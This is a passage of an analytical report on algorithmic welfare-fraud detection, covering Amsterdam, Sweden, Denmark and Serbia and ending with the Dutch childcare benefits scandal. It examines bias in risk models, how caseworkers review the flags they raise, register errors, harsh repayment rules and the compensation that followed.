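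Amsterdam piloted the new model on real applications in 2023, from June to August according to Lighthouse, or from April to July according to the city's entry in the Dutch register of government algorithms. This time the model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. The number of investigations mostly went up, and they were hardly more likely to find a problem than those the caseworkers had chosen. In late November 2023 the city announced it was shelving Smart Check.

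The results do not prove that caseworkers select better than a model. Smart Check completely replaced their screening during the pilot, so the city had to compare it with their earlier screening of other applications. The threshold was also probably too low. More than half of the training cases had merited an investigation, whereas caseworkers had been flagging only about 7%. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of investigations, but the threshold does not explain why the bias changed direction.

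Amsterdam's officials, unlike Rotterdam's, compared results across groups before and during the pilot. This allowed them to stop a faulty selection after a few months.

### Sweden's parental benefit

Försäkringskassan, the Swedish Social Insurance Agency, pays a temporary benefit to parents who miss work to care for a sick child. The agency says in its *Bidragsbrott* (2025) that it pays nearly 9 billion kronor a year to about 900,000 parents and usually relies on what they state in their applications. It had used machine learning since at least 2013 to pick out applicants for investigation.

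Lighthouse and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet spent three years asking the agency about the model, and it refused nearly every request. It once told them that figures it had already published in its annual reports were confidential. The reporters eventually obtained data from the agency's inspectorate, ISF, which had studied the model in 2018.

The data covered 6,129 investigations from 2017. The model had selected 5,082 of the people investigated, and the agency had picked the other 1,047 at random. The random group makes the evidence strong because it shows how often each kind of applicant actually made mistakes. Women made no more mistakes than men, but the model was over 1.5 times as likely to select them, according to Lighthouse Reports' *How we tested outcome data against six different statistical fairness definitions*.

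| Comparison | How many times as likely the model was to select them | The same, for applicants who had made no mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Over 1.5 | Over 1.7 |
| Foreign and Swedish background | Nearly 2.5 | 2.4 |
| Without and with a university degree | Over 3.3 | Over 3 |
| Below and above median income | Nearly 3 | Over 3 |

Among applicants who had made no mistake, those with a foreign background were much more likely to face an investigation than those with a Swedish background. But the model's flags were right 1.2 times as often for people with a foreign background as for people with a Swedish background, so an agency that checked only how often its flags were right might conclude that the model favoured immigrants.

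The data are now nine years old, and the agency has refused to release anything more recent. The reporters never saw the model or its variables, so they could not explain the disparities. They also could not analyze combinations of characteristics, for example to see how the model treated women with a foreign background.

### What happened to the parents

According to Amnesty International, the agency's caseworkers do standard checks that allow for honest mistakes, while a separate control department investigates cases where it suspects criminal intent. Applicants with the highest scores automatically went to the control department. The score therefore influenced both whether officials looked at an application and how they treated the applicant from the start.

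Lighthouse Reports (2024) says the control investigators have enormous powers and work in a part of the offices that other employees cannot enter. The agency delayed payments during investigations, and some parents could not afford basic essentials. They did not know that an algorithm had selected them, so they had no reason to challenge it.

The evidence of intent was often thin. To estimate fraud, the agency counted any application with two or more wrongly paid days as deliberate, without investigating whether it was. This classed nearly a quarter of applications with mistakes as fraud. A four-day limit would have cut that to just over 6%. In 2022 the control department investigated 5,520 cases of suspected fraud and referred 1,686 to the police. In 2023 prosecutors reported the outcome of 1,054 cases, of which 249 ended in a conviction or a plea bargain.

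A low conviction rate doesn't show that the other parents were honest, since intent is hard to prove. But an agency that suspects people of a crime because of a score ought to have better evidence that high scores correlate with intent.

### The warnings and the agency's defence

Officials had raised concerns long before the reporters did. In 2016 Sweden's Integrity Committee called the practice "citizen profiling" and warned of extreme risks to personal integrity. In 2018 ISF concluded that the model "in its current design does not pass for equal treatment". The agency rejected this finding and questioned the inspectorate's method. In 2020 the agency's own data protection officer questioned whether the system was legal.

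The agency designed a procedure for testing equal treatment, but it was very easy to pass. Staff compare each group's share of the people the model selects with its share of a random sample. A group fails this step if the model doubles or halves its share, or changes it by more than 30 percentage points. Men made up 44% of the random sample in 2017, so the model could have selected about three and a half women for every man before men's share halved. If a group fails, staff check how often the model is right about that group. If the group fails again, the legal department can still approve the model. When the reporters applied the procedure to the 2017 data, the model passed.

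Anders Viseth, who oversaw the agency's fraud algorithms, did not dispute the analysis. He argued that being selected for investigation is not a disadvantage, because a human investigator always makes the final decision. The agency added that its models were more accurate than random selection, and that people entitled to benefits would receive them whether or not the system flagged their application.

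Even if investigators always reached the right decision, this defence would not account for the harm to a parent whose money arrived late. If selection harmed nobody, the agency would also have no need for its procedure to test whether selection treats groups equally. When the reporters asked why it had created the procedure, the agency said only that this was "appropriate".

In June 2025 the Swedish data protection authority, IMY, opened an inquiry and mentioned the Lighthouse article in its letter to the agency (IMY, *Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*, 2025). The agency replied in September that it had stopped using the model about a month earlier and had no current plans to bring it back. IMY closed the case in November without deciding whether the scoring had been lawful (IMY, *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*, 2025).

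The agency suspended the model to assess whether the model complied with the EU's AI Act, a spokesperson said, according to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*. It did not say that the model was unfair. The agency also now receives absence data from employers, which it expects to be fairly accurate. This data seems a better basis for a check. If an employer's records show that a parent was at work on a day for which the parent claimed the benefit, the caseworker can investigate that specific discrepancy and the parent can respond to it.

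Only the model for parental benefit is known to have stopped. In a March 2026 report to the government, Försäkringskassan (2026) said that it still used data-driven methods for various kinds of checks, which could mean anything from simple rules to another scoring model. The Swedish National Audit Office's *Ethnic discrimination* (2026) examined how the state counters ethnic discrimination and covered seven agencies, including Försäkringskassan. The government agreed with the auditors that weak preventive work creates a clear risk that discrimination goes undetected. It added that agencies are unsure which methods they may use to look for it.

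## Caseworkers and benefit registers in Denmark and Serbia

Försäkringskassan can now check a claim against an employer's records, but this works only if the record is right, or if the caseworker can discover that it is wrong and act on that. Denmark and Serbia have both linked government databases to check who should receive benefits. Danish staff investigate the suspicions these checks raise, while Serbian social workers receive records that conflict with the rules. In the cases researchers have documented, the social workers usually treated the records as correct.

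Benefits offices cannot inspect every home and car, so they all presume to some extent that official registers are correct. This saves a great deal of work and usually gives the right answer, but when an entry is wrong, the person who depends on the benefit has to prove it.

### The data Denmark joins

Denmark created Udbetaling Danmark (UDK, "Pay Out Denmark") in 2012 to take over many benefits from the municipalities. ATP, a company that already handled pensions, does the work for UDK. In 2021 UDK paid about 241 billion kroner (32 billion euros) to some 2.4 million people.

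UDK combines data held by other authorities to look for fraud and mistakes. Amnesty International's *Coded Injustice* (2024) lists ten databases, which cover addresses and moves, citizenship, place of birth, marital status, household members, housing, income, tax, company ownership, student grants, sickness benefits, cars and health. The law does not require consent from recipients or the people who live with them. The Danish Agency for Labour Market and Recruitment says that UDK may combine only non-sensitive data, though the list includes health data.

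UDK's own staff acknowledge that the registers contain mistakes. One official said that the building register had more mistakes than the civil register, because an entry can date from when the house was built unless somebody updates it. The official thought that owners had an interest in keeping the entry accurate. A tenant presumably has less say over it, although UDK may use it to judge whether the tenant's home is suspiciously crowded.

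### How the models choose people

UDK reportedly had about 60 models in 2019. Amnesty International obtained documents on four of them, with many passages blacked out.

| Model | Main benefits | Whom it picks out |
|---|---|---|
| "Really Single" | Child allowance and pension supplement for single people | People whose home, household and income are unlike those of most recipients |
| "Model Abroad" | Pensions | People with weak ties to Denmark and stronger ties to a country outside the European Economic Area |
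| "Fictitious Employment" | Maternity and paternity benefits | People whose claims resemble known cases of invented jobs |
| "Unusual Sickness Absence" | Sickness benefit | People whose absences do not fit a common pattern |

"Really Single" uses a method called an isolation forest. The software picks a characteristic at random, such as the size of the home, splits people into groups at a random value, and repeats this until each person is in a separate group. Someone living alone in a very large house is separated after a few splits, whereas someone in an ordinary flat takes many. The model flags the people it separates soonest. It measures only how unusual a person's circumstances are, because it does not learn from past cases of fraud.

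Some groups are more likely than others to look unusual. A 2022 Danish study found that 3% of elderly people from the majority population lived in extended families, compared with 22% of those from Turkey and 41% of those from Pakistan. The model also uses income, partly to find people who report too little to live on. Such people may be hiding a partner's support or be very poor.

The "Fictitious Employment" model learns from past cases, but it had only 25 to 30, all from 2016. If three of 25 fraudulent claims shared some trait, the true share of all such frauds with that trait could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. A model that relies on such estimates may mostly reproduce the peculiarities of a few old cases.

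"Model Abroad" rates the strength of a person's ties to each country, using factors such as citizenship, travel, property and bank accounts. An official said that pensioners with foreign citizenship have more reason to move home. UDK says that ties to Denmark count for more than ties elsewhere, and that citizenship alone never produces more than a weak tie. Citizenship therefore cannot put anyone on the list by itself, but it could raise the rating of someone with a foreign bank account from weak to medium, while a Danish citizen with the same account stayed off the list.

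### From a flag to an investigation

UDK calls a doubt about a recipient a "wonder" (*undring*), and the models produce a "wonderlist" of people to look into. Other cases begin with tips from neighbours or reports from the police and tax authorities. UDK's control team handles 5,000 to 6,000 cases a year, about 1,800 of them from the models. An official wanted more of the cases to come from the models, but the law requires the team to take the cases that others send in.

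The team chooses how many flagged cases to receive, so it can avoid a queue so long that reviewers are tempted to sign files without reading them. Staff first decide whether a flagged case deserves an investigation. UDK gave Amnesty International these figures for 2023.

| Model or check | Flagged cases the team received | Investigations opened | Benefits stopped or reduced | Reductions as a share of investigations |
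|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Really Single" | 412 | 292 | 135 | 46% |
| "Model Abroad" | 511 | 351 | 36 | 10% |
| Parental benefits, including "Fictitious Employment" | 491 | 207 | 72 | 35% |

Staff dropped 564 of the 1,414 flagged cases, or 40%, before opening an investigation, which is reasonably good evidence that the review is more than nominal. But about seven in ten of the investigations they did open apparently changed nothing. These shares are approximate because, as UDK warns, a case may open in one year and close in the next.

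UDK judges its models by the share of flagged cases that the control team considers worth pursuing. "Really Single" (71%) and "Model Abroad" (69%) score about the same, yet investigations prompted by "Really Single" led to a reduction in benefits more than four times as often. The measure mainly reflects whether a case looks suspicious to staff, which is close to what the models select for.

Municipalities investigate some of the flagged people. UDK sends them the list but doesn't explain how the models work, so an investigator may know what a person is suspected of but not which facts led to the suspicion. Copenhagen's control unit uses income and tax records, immigration data and records of children in schools and childcare, and the law also lets municipal units obtain medical and bank information. An official in the Copenhagen unit said that the cases from UDK "more often than not" involved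 no fraud, and thought that people without casework experience had built the models.

### What claimants have to show

UDK responds to criticism by saying that a caseworker reviews each case before anything happens to the recipient. As in the example of the two groups, that review cannot undo the selection of cases. In Denmark the caseworker's decision can also be unusually subjective. Under UDK's guidelines, people cohabit if they share a household with someone they could marry and gain the same financial and practical advantages as a couple. A person can count as cohabiting without being in a relationship, and the guidelines set "no fixed boundaries" between single and cohabiting.

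It is much harder for a recipient to disprove a relationship than for an investigator to disprove a wrong address by visiting it. The pensioners' organisation Dane Age says that UDK has sent older people letters asking how much time they spend with someone, whether they eat together every day and whether they do chores for each other. Some people use their electricity and water bills to try to prove that they live alone.

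A former head of a Danish citizens' service recalled a divorced couple who lived on different floors of the same building. Their three children moved between the flats, and the family ate together twice a week and shared an old car. His staff had to decide whether this was one household. He thought it was not, but a caseworker might reasonably have disagreed.

After a man's wife moved to a nursing home because of her disability, his municipality sent him a letter suggesting that the couple register as separated. They had been married for 46 years, and he had to sign a statement that they intended to stay married. In another case, Vejen municipality concluded from a woman's Facebook posts that she lived with her boyfriend, and told her to repay 12,500 kroner. The National Appeals Board overturned the decision.

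There is no evidence that a model flagged any of these cases, and the citizens' service case predates UDK. The accounts still show what an investigation can involve, whatever started it. Danish law does not require an authority to tell people that an algorithm led to their case, so recipients would rarely know. Amnesty International also struggled to find people willing to talk about fraud investigations, because many feared the authorities' reaction.

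### What outsiders could not test

The investigators in Sweden had outcome data for people of different backgrounds, including a random sample. Amnesty International had no comparable data for Denmark. It asked UDK for the models' results by demographic group and proposed a joint audit. UDK turned down the audit, saying that the data was sensitive and that details of the models could help fraudsters. It also said that it did not hold the demographic data and that it continually overwrote the risk classifications.

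*Coded Injustice* therefore bases its finding of discrimination on the design of the models. The documents show that some models use citizenship, income and household size, but not how many more immigrants or poor people the models flag, or how many of those flags are wrong. UDK rejected the finding without a detailed explanation and has not shown that the models treat groups equally. If it keeps no results, it cannot check whether they do. UDK already has everyone's citizenship, so each time it runs a model it could save totals by citizenship and delete the names.

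Amnesty International also argued that the models might amount to social scoring, which the EU's AI Act bans. UDK denied this, saying its checks have a clear purpose and are proportionate. The ban took effect in February 2025, and the European Commission published guidelines on it the same month. Their examples of banned practices include a welfare agency estimating the likelihood of fraud from apparently unrelated facts, such as the nationality of a recipient's spouse. This resembles "Model Abroad", but the guidelines are not binding, and UDK can argue that ties abroad are relevant to whether a pensioner still lives in Denmark.

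### Serbia's Social Card register

Serbia's Social Card register applies fixed rules instead of making predictions. Amnesty International's *Trapped by Automation* (2023) describes its operation since the Social Card law took effect in March 2022. The register collects data about applicants for and recipients of social assistance from government databases and updates it periodically. Software checks the data against the eligibility conditions, such as income and asset limits. When the data conflicts with a condition, the register sends a red-flag notification to the local Centre for Social Work, where a social worker must review the case urgently. The social worker can then end or reduce the support, and the recipient has to appeal or apply again.

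Applicants used to collect many documents to prove that they qualified, and with the register they need fewer. But collecting the documents also gave them a chance to see what the office would rely on. Now the office can rely on a register entry that the applicant has never seen.

In April 2023, staff at a Centre for Social Work told a man called Dinko that his family of nine could no longer receive assistance because his father owned two cars, which he had registered in 2013 and 2016. Dinko said neither had ever been fit to drive and both had gone for scrap many years earlier. His father had not known he needed to deregister them. The family lost the benefit for months, along with access to a soup kitchen.

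The social worker probably couldn't have corrected the vehicle record, which belonged to another authority. But a home visit of a few hours could have established whether there were any cars, and might have saved the family months of hardship. Social workers used to have some discretion to take such things into account. They knew that car records were often unreliable, because scrap dealers who bought cars from Roma families frequently avoided tax by not registering the sale. The new system left social workers much less room to make visits or consider context.

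Formally, the register decides nothing, and the social worker remains responsible for the decision. Yet recipients most often reported being told, "There is nothing I can do, it's the new system from Belgrade that decided". These are recipients' recollections, and a social worker might blame the system to avoid an argument. But social workers had not been trained to treat the register's output as an aid, and if they believed they could not override it, the effect on recipients was the same as if they could not.

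Another case suggests that the rules did allow a different answer. In February 2023 a woman called Mirjana lost her daughter and could not pay for the funeral, so a human rights organisation sent her 20,000 dinars (about 170 euros). The bank record was accurate, but the register wrongly counted the money as income, and she lost her assistance. With free legal help, Mirjana won an appeal on her second attempt, after months without support. Her success suggests that the first review could have corrected the mistake instead of repeating it.

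Bogdan, a father of four young children, could not find out where the error came from. When he tried to renew his assistance in March 2023, the Centre told him that he had 90,000 dinars (770 euros) in a bank account. He said he had no bank account. Staff could not give him any information about the account, but told him that he had to get the paperwork to prove them wrong.

### When a reliable register is often wrong

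A register is most likely to be wrong in the cases that social workers see. Suppose that 2,000 of 100,000 recipients own a car that disqualifies them, and the register lists every one of them. It also wrongly lists a car for 1% of the other 98,000 people. The register is then right about 99% of recipients, but 980 of its 2,980 flags, about a third, are wrong. A social worker who trusts the flags because the register is nearly always right will make many mistakes.

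Social workers receive no notification when the register makes an error in the recipient's favour, such as missing a car, so the only mistakes that reach them are those that threaten someone's support.

The register also seems to respond mainly to changes that reduce what a person can claim. According to Amnesty International, someone who earns extra money in one month can soon face a review and lose the benefit. If the income stops the next month, the register does not restore the payment, because the person is no longer in the system. Someone who does casual work can therefore have to reapply after one month of higher earnings, and go without support in the meantime.

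### How many people lost support

Government figures show 176,000 recipients in August 2023, 35,000 fewer than in March 2022, a fall of about a sixth in a year and a half. European Data Journalism Network's *Serbia, algorithmic discrimination rehearsals* reports a similar starting figure of 211,266 recipients in February 2022, counted by A11, a Belgrade human rights organisation that campaigns against the law.

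Nobody has established how much of the fall the register caused, as Amnesty International acknowledges. It also describes a continuing decline in the number of recipients. Some people will have found work, moved away or stopped applying, and the register will have correctly identified others as ineligible. But 35,000 is a net figure, so if new recipients joined in the same period, more than 35,000 people must have left.

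Around 7% of Serbia's population still lived below the absolute poverty line, so falling need is a less likely explanation. But the poverty rate is an unreliable guide to how many people qualified for assistance, because the income threshold of 11,445 dinars (97 euros) a month was below the poverty line of 12,500, and a family could be very poor and still earn slightly too much. The government could largely answer the question by publishing how many notifications social workers received, how many led to a loss of support and how many of those decisions were overturned on appeal.

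All 21 recipients whom Amnesty International interviewed had lost support after the law took effect, so the interviews can show how the register fails but not how often. Oman Observer's *The poorest miss out in digital system* (2023) adds the case of Jovana Andjela, a single mother in Belgrade who lost a benefit of about 10,000 dinars a month. A social worker gave her no explanation and no way to challenge the decision.

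### The government, the World Bank and the court

The Serbian government said the law would deliver assistance more fairly and efficiently and prevent fraud. The World Bank paid for the register in 2021 as part of an 82.6 million euro loan for public sector reform. According to RFE/RL, a US-funded broadcaster, the Bank describes such registers as a "tool for inclusion". Amnesty International wrote to the Bank five times without a reply before publishing its report, and could not tell whether the Bank had assessed the risks to recipients beforehand.

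A register could increase inclusion if officials also used it to find people who qualify but have not claimed. About 250,000 people in Serbia lived in poverty without assistance because they did not meet the conditions for it, and a register that applies the same conditions more strictly does not help them.

The Constitutional Court was reviewing the law by December 2022, when human rights groups from several countries submitted a legal opinion against it, according to Biometric Update's *Digital ID schemes marginalizing Roma in Serbia, Rohingyas in Myanmar*. ESCR-Net, which coordinated the opinion, says the groups argue that the law restricts the right to social security, particularly for Roma, and that the data processing seems designed to exclude existing recipients. The court was reviewing the law as a whole. Mirjana's appeal dealt only with her own payment, and an individual appeal can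 restore one person's support without changing how the register classifies later charitable gifts.

Serbia is outside the EU, so the AI Act does not apply there. Denmark is in the EU, but Amnesty International expected that the Act's duties for high-risk systems would not reach UDK's models until August 2030. Both reports describe the systems as they were in 2023 and 2024, and either country may have changed its practice since.

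### What each caseworker lacks

Danish staff can drop a case, and in 2023 they dropped hundreds, while Serbian social workers apparently felt unable to, even though they should have the easier job. Serbian social workers can usually explain why the register raised a flag, for example because it shows two cars, and the recipient can respond to that. A Danish investigator may not know why the "Really Single" model selected someone, and the cause may be only an unusual combination of rooms, people and income.

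In Denmark, investigators mainly lack information. UDK could give them the facts that made a person stand out, so they could rule out an outdated building record before writing to anyone. It could also judge each model by how often the investigations it prompts find an error, which would have exposed the weakness of "Model Abroad".

In Serbia, social workers need the authority to disregard a register entry, with a written reason, when they have good evidence that it is wrong. The state could also keep paying benefits until it has decided an appeal. Three more months of assistance for one person came to about 34,000 dinars, or 290 euros, at 2023 rates. The state could try to recover that money from someone who turned out not to qualify, but back pay after a successful appeal comes too late for a family that could not buy food in the meantime.

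## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

For years the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused parents of childcare benefit fraud and demanded back everything they had received, often because of a small mistake. The scandal harmed tens of thousands of families, became public in 2018 and led the Dutch government to resign in January 2021. Like the Serbian social workers who felt unable to disregard a register, the officials who checked these parents' files could not be lenient. The tax authority and the highest court in benefit cases both read the law as requiring full repayment after even a minor error.

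### From application to payment

The Dutch state covers part of the cost of registered childcare for parents who work or study. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the share is 33.3% for high-income families and up to 96% for low-income families. The state pays in advance, based on the information parents give about the coming months. It later calculates the final amount, and parents must repay any excess.

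*De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2020), the Dutch data protection authority's report on how the tax authority used applicants' nationality, describes how applications were processed. About 583,000 households received the benefit. Parents entered their details online, and software at the tax authority's benefits department, Toeslagen, calculated the amount and drafted an award. Once a month, the software set aside a small number of doubtful applications for an official to check by hand, then turned the remaining drafts into formal decisions and prepared the payments.

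The official could check the data, phone the parent, write to ask for evidence or invite the parent to a service desk. If everything was in order, the official released the payment along with any arrears.

Toeslagen had to pay within eight weeks, so it usually paid first and checked later. This was a political choice that made the benefit quick to obtain, but it also meant a parent could repeat the same mistake every month for a year before anyone noticed. By the time Toeslagen checked, most parents had presumably passed the money on to the childcare provider.

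### The risk classification model

In 2013 Toeslagen began using a risk classification model to choose some applications for manual checks. Toeslagen's director told the data protection authority's investigators that the aim was to catch errors early and so spare parents large repayments. Staff trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect applications and regularly added new ones, so officials called it self-learning. The model gave each application points on several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the nursery, and turned the total into a score between 0 and 1.

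An employee said that officials checked the 100 applications with the highest scores, but Toeslagen itself said that they in principle checked every application scoring above 0.8 and then those with the next highest scores.

One indicator was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The tax authority said the model had used it since 2013, but staff had not documented any training of the model before March 2016, so the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens could confirm its use only from then until October 2018. On the May 2018 scorecard, one value of this indicator added eight points and the other subtracted one. The director said not being Dutch raised an applicant's score but could not produce a high score by itself. The model ignored second nationalities and did not distinguish between foreign nationalities.

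Nationality matters to the benefit only because foreigners must be living in the Netherlands lawfully to qualify. But the model had no indicator for lawful residence. It put a German nurse who was registered with her municipality and entitled to the benefit in the same category as someone with no right to live in the country.

Toeslagen removed the indicator in October 2018 because retraining had shown that it no longer helped predict errors. The tax authority said this was because better public information and an improved application form had reduced incorrect claims. It did not say that the indicator had been unfair, so a later round of training could presumably have brought it back.

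The official who received a flagged application could not see which indicators had raised its score. The tax authority confirmed in writing that this person did not know why the system had selected the case. Hiding the reasons could in theory stop an official from repeating the model's bias, but it did not shield officials from the applicant's nationality, which they could still see in the file.

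An official who did not know why a case had been flagged had to search the whole file for a problem. If the official had known that the main reason was, for example, a long journey to the nursery, they could have phoned the parent, learned that the nursery was next to her office and closed the case.

### Investigations of whole groups

Much of the harm came from separate investigations that targeted groups of parents. A criminal gang had brought people from Bulgaria to register at Dutch addresses, claimed benefits in their names and sent them home with a little cash. In 2013, amid political pressure to act on fraud, the tax authority set up the Combiteam Aanpak Facilitators (CAF) to find people who organised such schemes. In childcare, the team mostly suspected nurseries and the agencies that match families with childminders.

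A case began with a tip from the police, the municipal health service or another part of the tax authority. The tip might be, for example, that a childminder's timesheets did not add up or that somebody had logged in for several applicants from one internet address. Staff then gathered data on all the applicants connected with the tip, including any second nationality, and put a table of their nationalities in an internal summary. Toeslagen reasoned that people from the same circle might be acting together, and that a shared nationality could be a sign of this.

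Staff also looked for suspicious groups before they had a tip. In July 2013 Toeslagen ordered a monthly count of applicants by nationality to see whether applications from one group were rising. It said a rise had no consequences unless there were other signs of fraud. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens could not check this because the employee responsible, citing privacy law, had deleted the queries, and only one set of results survived, in an employee's own files.

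Amnesty International reports that a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality led to an investigation of all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. Nextens, a Dutch tax news service, describes a nursery in Almere where half the parents had lost their benefit, almost all of them of foreign origin.

The risk model had a minor role in these investigations. The tax authority said that the CAF team did not use the model to select cases, but sometimes looked up applicants' scores to see whether a tip involved many high-risk applications. The scores already reflected whether applicants were Dutch, so nationality could count against the same people twice.

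### Full repayment for a small mistake

However a parent came under investigation, a small mistake could be ruinous. According to Amnesty International, a missing signature on the childcare contract, or a late or incomplete payment of the parent's own contribution, was enough for the tax authority to reclaim all the benefit it had paid and stop future payments. These demands could easily reach tens of thousands of euros. As an example, Amnesty cites a judgment of 8 March 2017 by the Council of State, the highest court in benefit cases.

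Suppose that two families each have childcare costs of €12,500 in a year, and that each pays €200 less than it should. The amounts are hypothetical, but the percentages are real. Under the proportional rule in the table, a family receives the benefit only on the costs that it and the state actually covered.

| | Low-income family | High-income family |
|---|---|---|
| Share of costs the state pays | 96% | 33.3% |
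| Benefit received | €12,000 | €4,163 |
| Family's own contribution | €500 | €8,337 |
| Unpaid part of the contribution | €200 | €200 |
| Repayment under a proportional rule | €192 | €67 |
| Repayment under the all-or-nothing rule | €12,000 | €4,163 |

The poorer family has to repay nearly three times as much for the same mistake because it needed more help. If it paid €200 too little in each of three years, it would owe €36,000.

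The size of the debt also affected how the authority treated parents. If officials had labelled parents as fraudsters and the parents had to repay more than €3,000 in total, the authority recorded "deliberate intent or gross negligence" by default, without checking for either, and those parents could not repay in instalments. It had adopted this threshold to get through thousands of requests for payment plans more quickly. Under a proportional rule, both families in the table would owe far less than €3,000, but the all-or-nothing rule puts them both above it. The authority was therefore treating a debt inflated by its own rule as evidence of intent.

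An official with plenty of time, a full explanation of the flag and no bias would still have had to send the low-income family a demand for €12,000. €200 was in fact missing, and everyone in authority read the law as requiring that demand. The official lacked the freedom to decide otherwise, which is one of the six conditions for effective oversight, and improving the other five would have made little difference to this family. The official did have discretion to be harsher, and could label a parent a fraudster over even a trivial error.

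Careful review could still have helped parents who had made no mistake, but the authority often did not answer parents who asked which document was missing or which information was wrong. It also had a financial reason not to look for innocent explanations, because it had to recover enough money from alleged fraudsters to cover the cost of its fraud detection.

### The checks outside the casework

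These parents needed someone outside the casework to change the rule or stop the investigations. Several people and institutions could have tried, and some understood the problem early.

In 2016 and 2017 four public bodies, including the Netherlands Court of Audit and the Scientific Council for Government Policy, warned that the design of the benefits system could quickly get people into serious financial trouble. They were writing about debt in general and did not have the files on the fraud cases.

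In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at Toeslagen, wrote an internal memo about parents who had used one childminding agency in Eindhoven. She concluded that the department had treated them wrongly and advised it to compensate them. Her advice was correct, but she could not carry it out herself. Her superiors did not follow it, and the memo became public only in 2020.

The National Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about public bodies, concluded in an August 2017 report that Toeslagen had been disproportionately harsh towards 232 families. An ombudsman can recommend a remedy but cannot order one. In February 2018 he began a second investigation, into the risk profiles Toeslagen used to select childcare benefit claims, but he dropped it that December.

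The data protection authority had more power, since it could demand documents and impose fines, but it began by relying on the organisation it was investigating. In April and July 2017, the regulator received tips that Toeslagen was recording second nationalities and checking foreigners more often. The tax authority replied in July that it had no data on the second nationalities of Dutch applicants and did not use nationality to select people for extra checks. In April 2019 the director of Toeslagen conceded that this statement had been incorrect or incomplete.

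Inspectors who visited that month saw a record on screen that listed a person as both Dutch and Turkish. In January 2020 the system still held the second nationality of 110,000 Dutch citizens, of whom 3,400 had applied for childcare benefit. Part of the breakthrough came from documents that the tax authority had sent to the Ombudsman for an investigation he later dropped. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens then requested those documents.

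Parliament had helped to create the problem. *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law"), the 2024 report of the parliamentary committee of inquiry into Fraud Policy and Public Service, found that members of parliament passed poor laws, failed to repair them and pushed for tougher action on fraud. It adds that the media both encouraged the policy and exposed its results. A few members, notably Renske Leijten and Pieter Omtzigt, pressed ministers for answers, but parliament did not appoint a committee to investigate the scandal until July 2020.

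The Council of State could have changed the rule itself. It heard parents' appeals and saw how much each family stood to lose and for what mistake. Until October 2019 it held that the law did not allow a smaller repayment. That month it changed its interpretation and allowed the tax authority to consider a family's circumstances and reclaim only part of the money.

The court did this without waiting for a new statute, which suggests that a more lenient reading had been available for years. Judges have reason to apply a strict law as parliament wrote it, and parliament had not asked for leniency. But while the court upheld the strict reading, Toeslagen could tell critics it was only following the law. The 2024 committee concluded that the administrative courts had known about the devastating results and ignored them. It recommended moving these judges from the Council of State, which also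 advises the government on new laws, to the ordinary judiciary.

Nearly everyone who could see the harm depended on someone else to end it. Palmen needed her managers to act, and the Ombudsman needed the tax authority to accept his findings. But the court could act without anyone's permission, and once it changed its position, officials could change theirs.

### How much of the harm came from the model?

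The official investigations agree that the state treated parents unjustly, but they differ on how much the model contributed. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens looked only at the use of nationality data. It found three violations of privacy law: keeping records of Dutch applicants' second nationalities, using citizenship in the model, and using nationality to look for organised fraud. It called the last two discriminatory. It did not try to establish how many families had lost money because of each violation.

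An advisory committee on the benefits system reported in 2019 and 2020 that Toeslagen had deliberately sought out and crossed the limits of its enforcement powers. *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), a parliamentary committee's report from December 2020, found that for years parents had had no chance of proving their innocence. In 2024, the parliamentary committee of inquiry into Fraud Policy and Public Service blamed badly designed laws, budget cuts, financial incentives and courts that offered no protection. It said that the sharing of unlawfully processed data and unsubstantiated risk scores had made the consequences worse.

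Amnesty International's report focuses on the model and concludes that its use amounted to racial profiling. It calls the model a "small but important" part of the scandal, though readers could easily conclude from its focus that an algorithm was the cause. The report also says that selection by the model immediately suspended a parent's payments. According to the tax authority's account, as recorded by the data protection authority, selection could delay payment of a new award or a changed amount. Either could be serious for a family with rent to pay, but a delay is much less severe than a demand to repay several years' benefits.

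A rough calculation supports the view that the model's share was small. If officials checked 100 of its flags each month, it would have sent them about 7,200 applications between 2013 and the end of 2018. By June 2021, 42,000 parents had come forward as victims. Even if each flag had concerned a different family and all of those families had been harmed, the model would account for about a sixth of the victims. There may have been more flags, since Toeslagen said that in principle it checked every application scoring above 0.8. But many flagged applicants presumably received their money after a check, which would lower the model's share.

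The repayment rule seems to have contributed most to the total harm. Without Toeslagen's model, the CAF team would still have investigated nurseries and their customers, and parents with a missing signature would still have had to repay their full benefit. If the court had adopted its 2019 interpretation of the law in 2013, families would have faced much smaller demands, however they were selected.

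The use of nationality affected who was harmed. In January 2021 the government admitted that parents with a foreign or dual nationality had been more likely to face investigation. A 2022 study by the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that the tax authority's methods more often hit people with a foreign background hard. Neither finding separates the model's effect from that of the group investigations, which also selected people by nationality, and more openly.

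### Compensation

In December 2020 the state secretary for finance promised at least €30,000 to every parent whom the authority had wrongly accused of fraud. By June 2021, 19,000 of the 42,000 parents who had come forward had received at least that much, a total of at least €570 million. According to Amnesty International, about 70,000 children also received compensation.

A fixed sum lets the government pay families without first calculating each one's losses. But the low-income family in the table would have repaid €36,000 over three years, so €30,000 would not cover even the repaid benefit, let alone an eviction or a lost job. Parents with larger losses could claim more, but many waited a long time for the authorities to assess their claims. Reviewers found the procedure so complex that it was almost unworkable, and ministers kept changing it in response to political demands. Amnesty International's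 main objection was that the scheme compensated parents for false accusations but not specifically for discrimination.

The state secretary accepted the data protection authority's conclusions in July 2020, according to Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021). The trade magazine Computable reported that the authority later fined the finance minister, who was legally responsible for the data, €2.75 million. The fine passed from one part of the state to another, so it probably had more value as a public judgement than as a punishment. It was also less than 1% of what the state had already paid the first 19,000 parents.

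### Dutch policy on fraud profiling since the scandal

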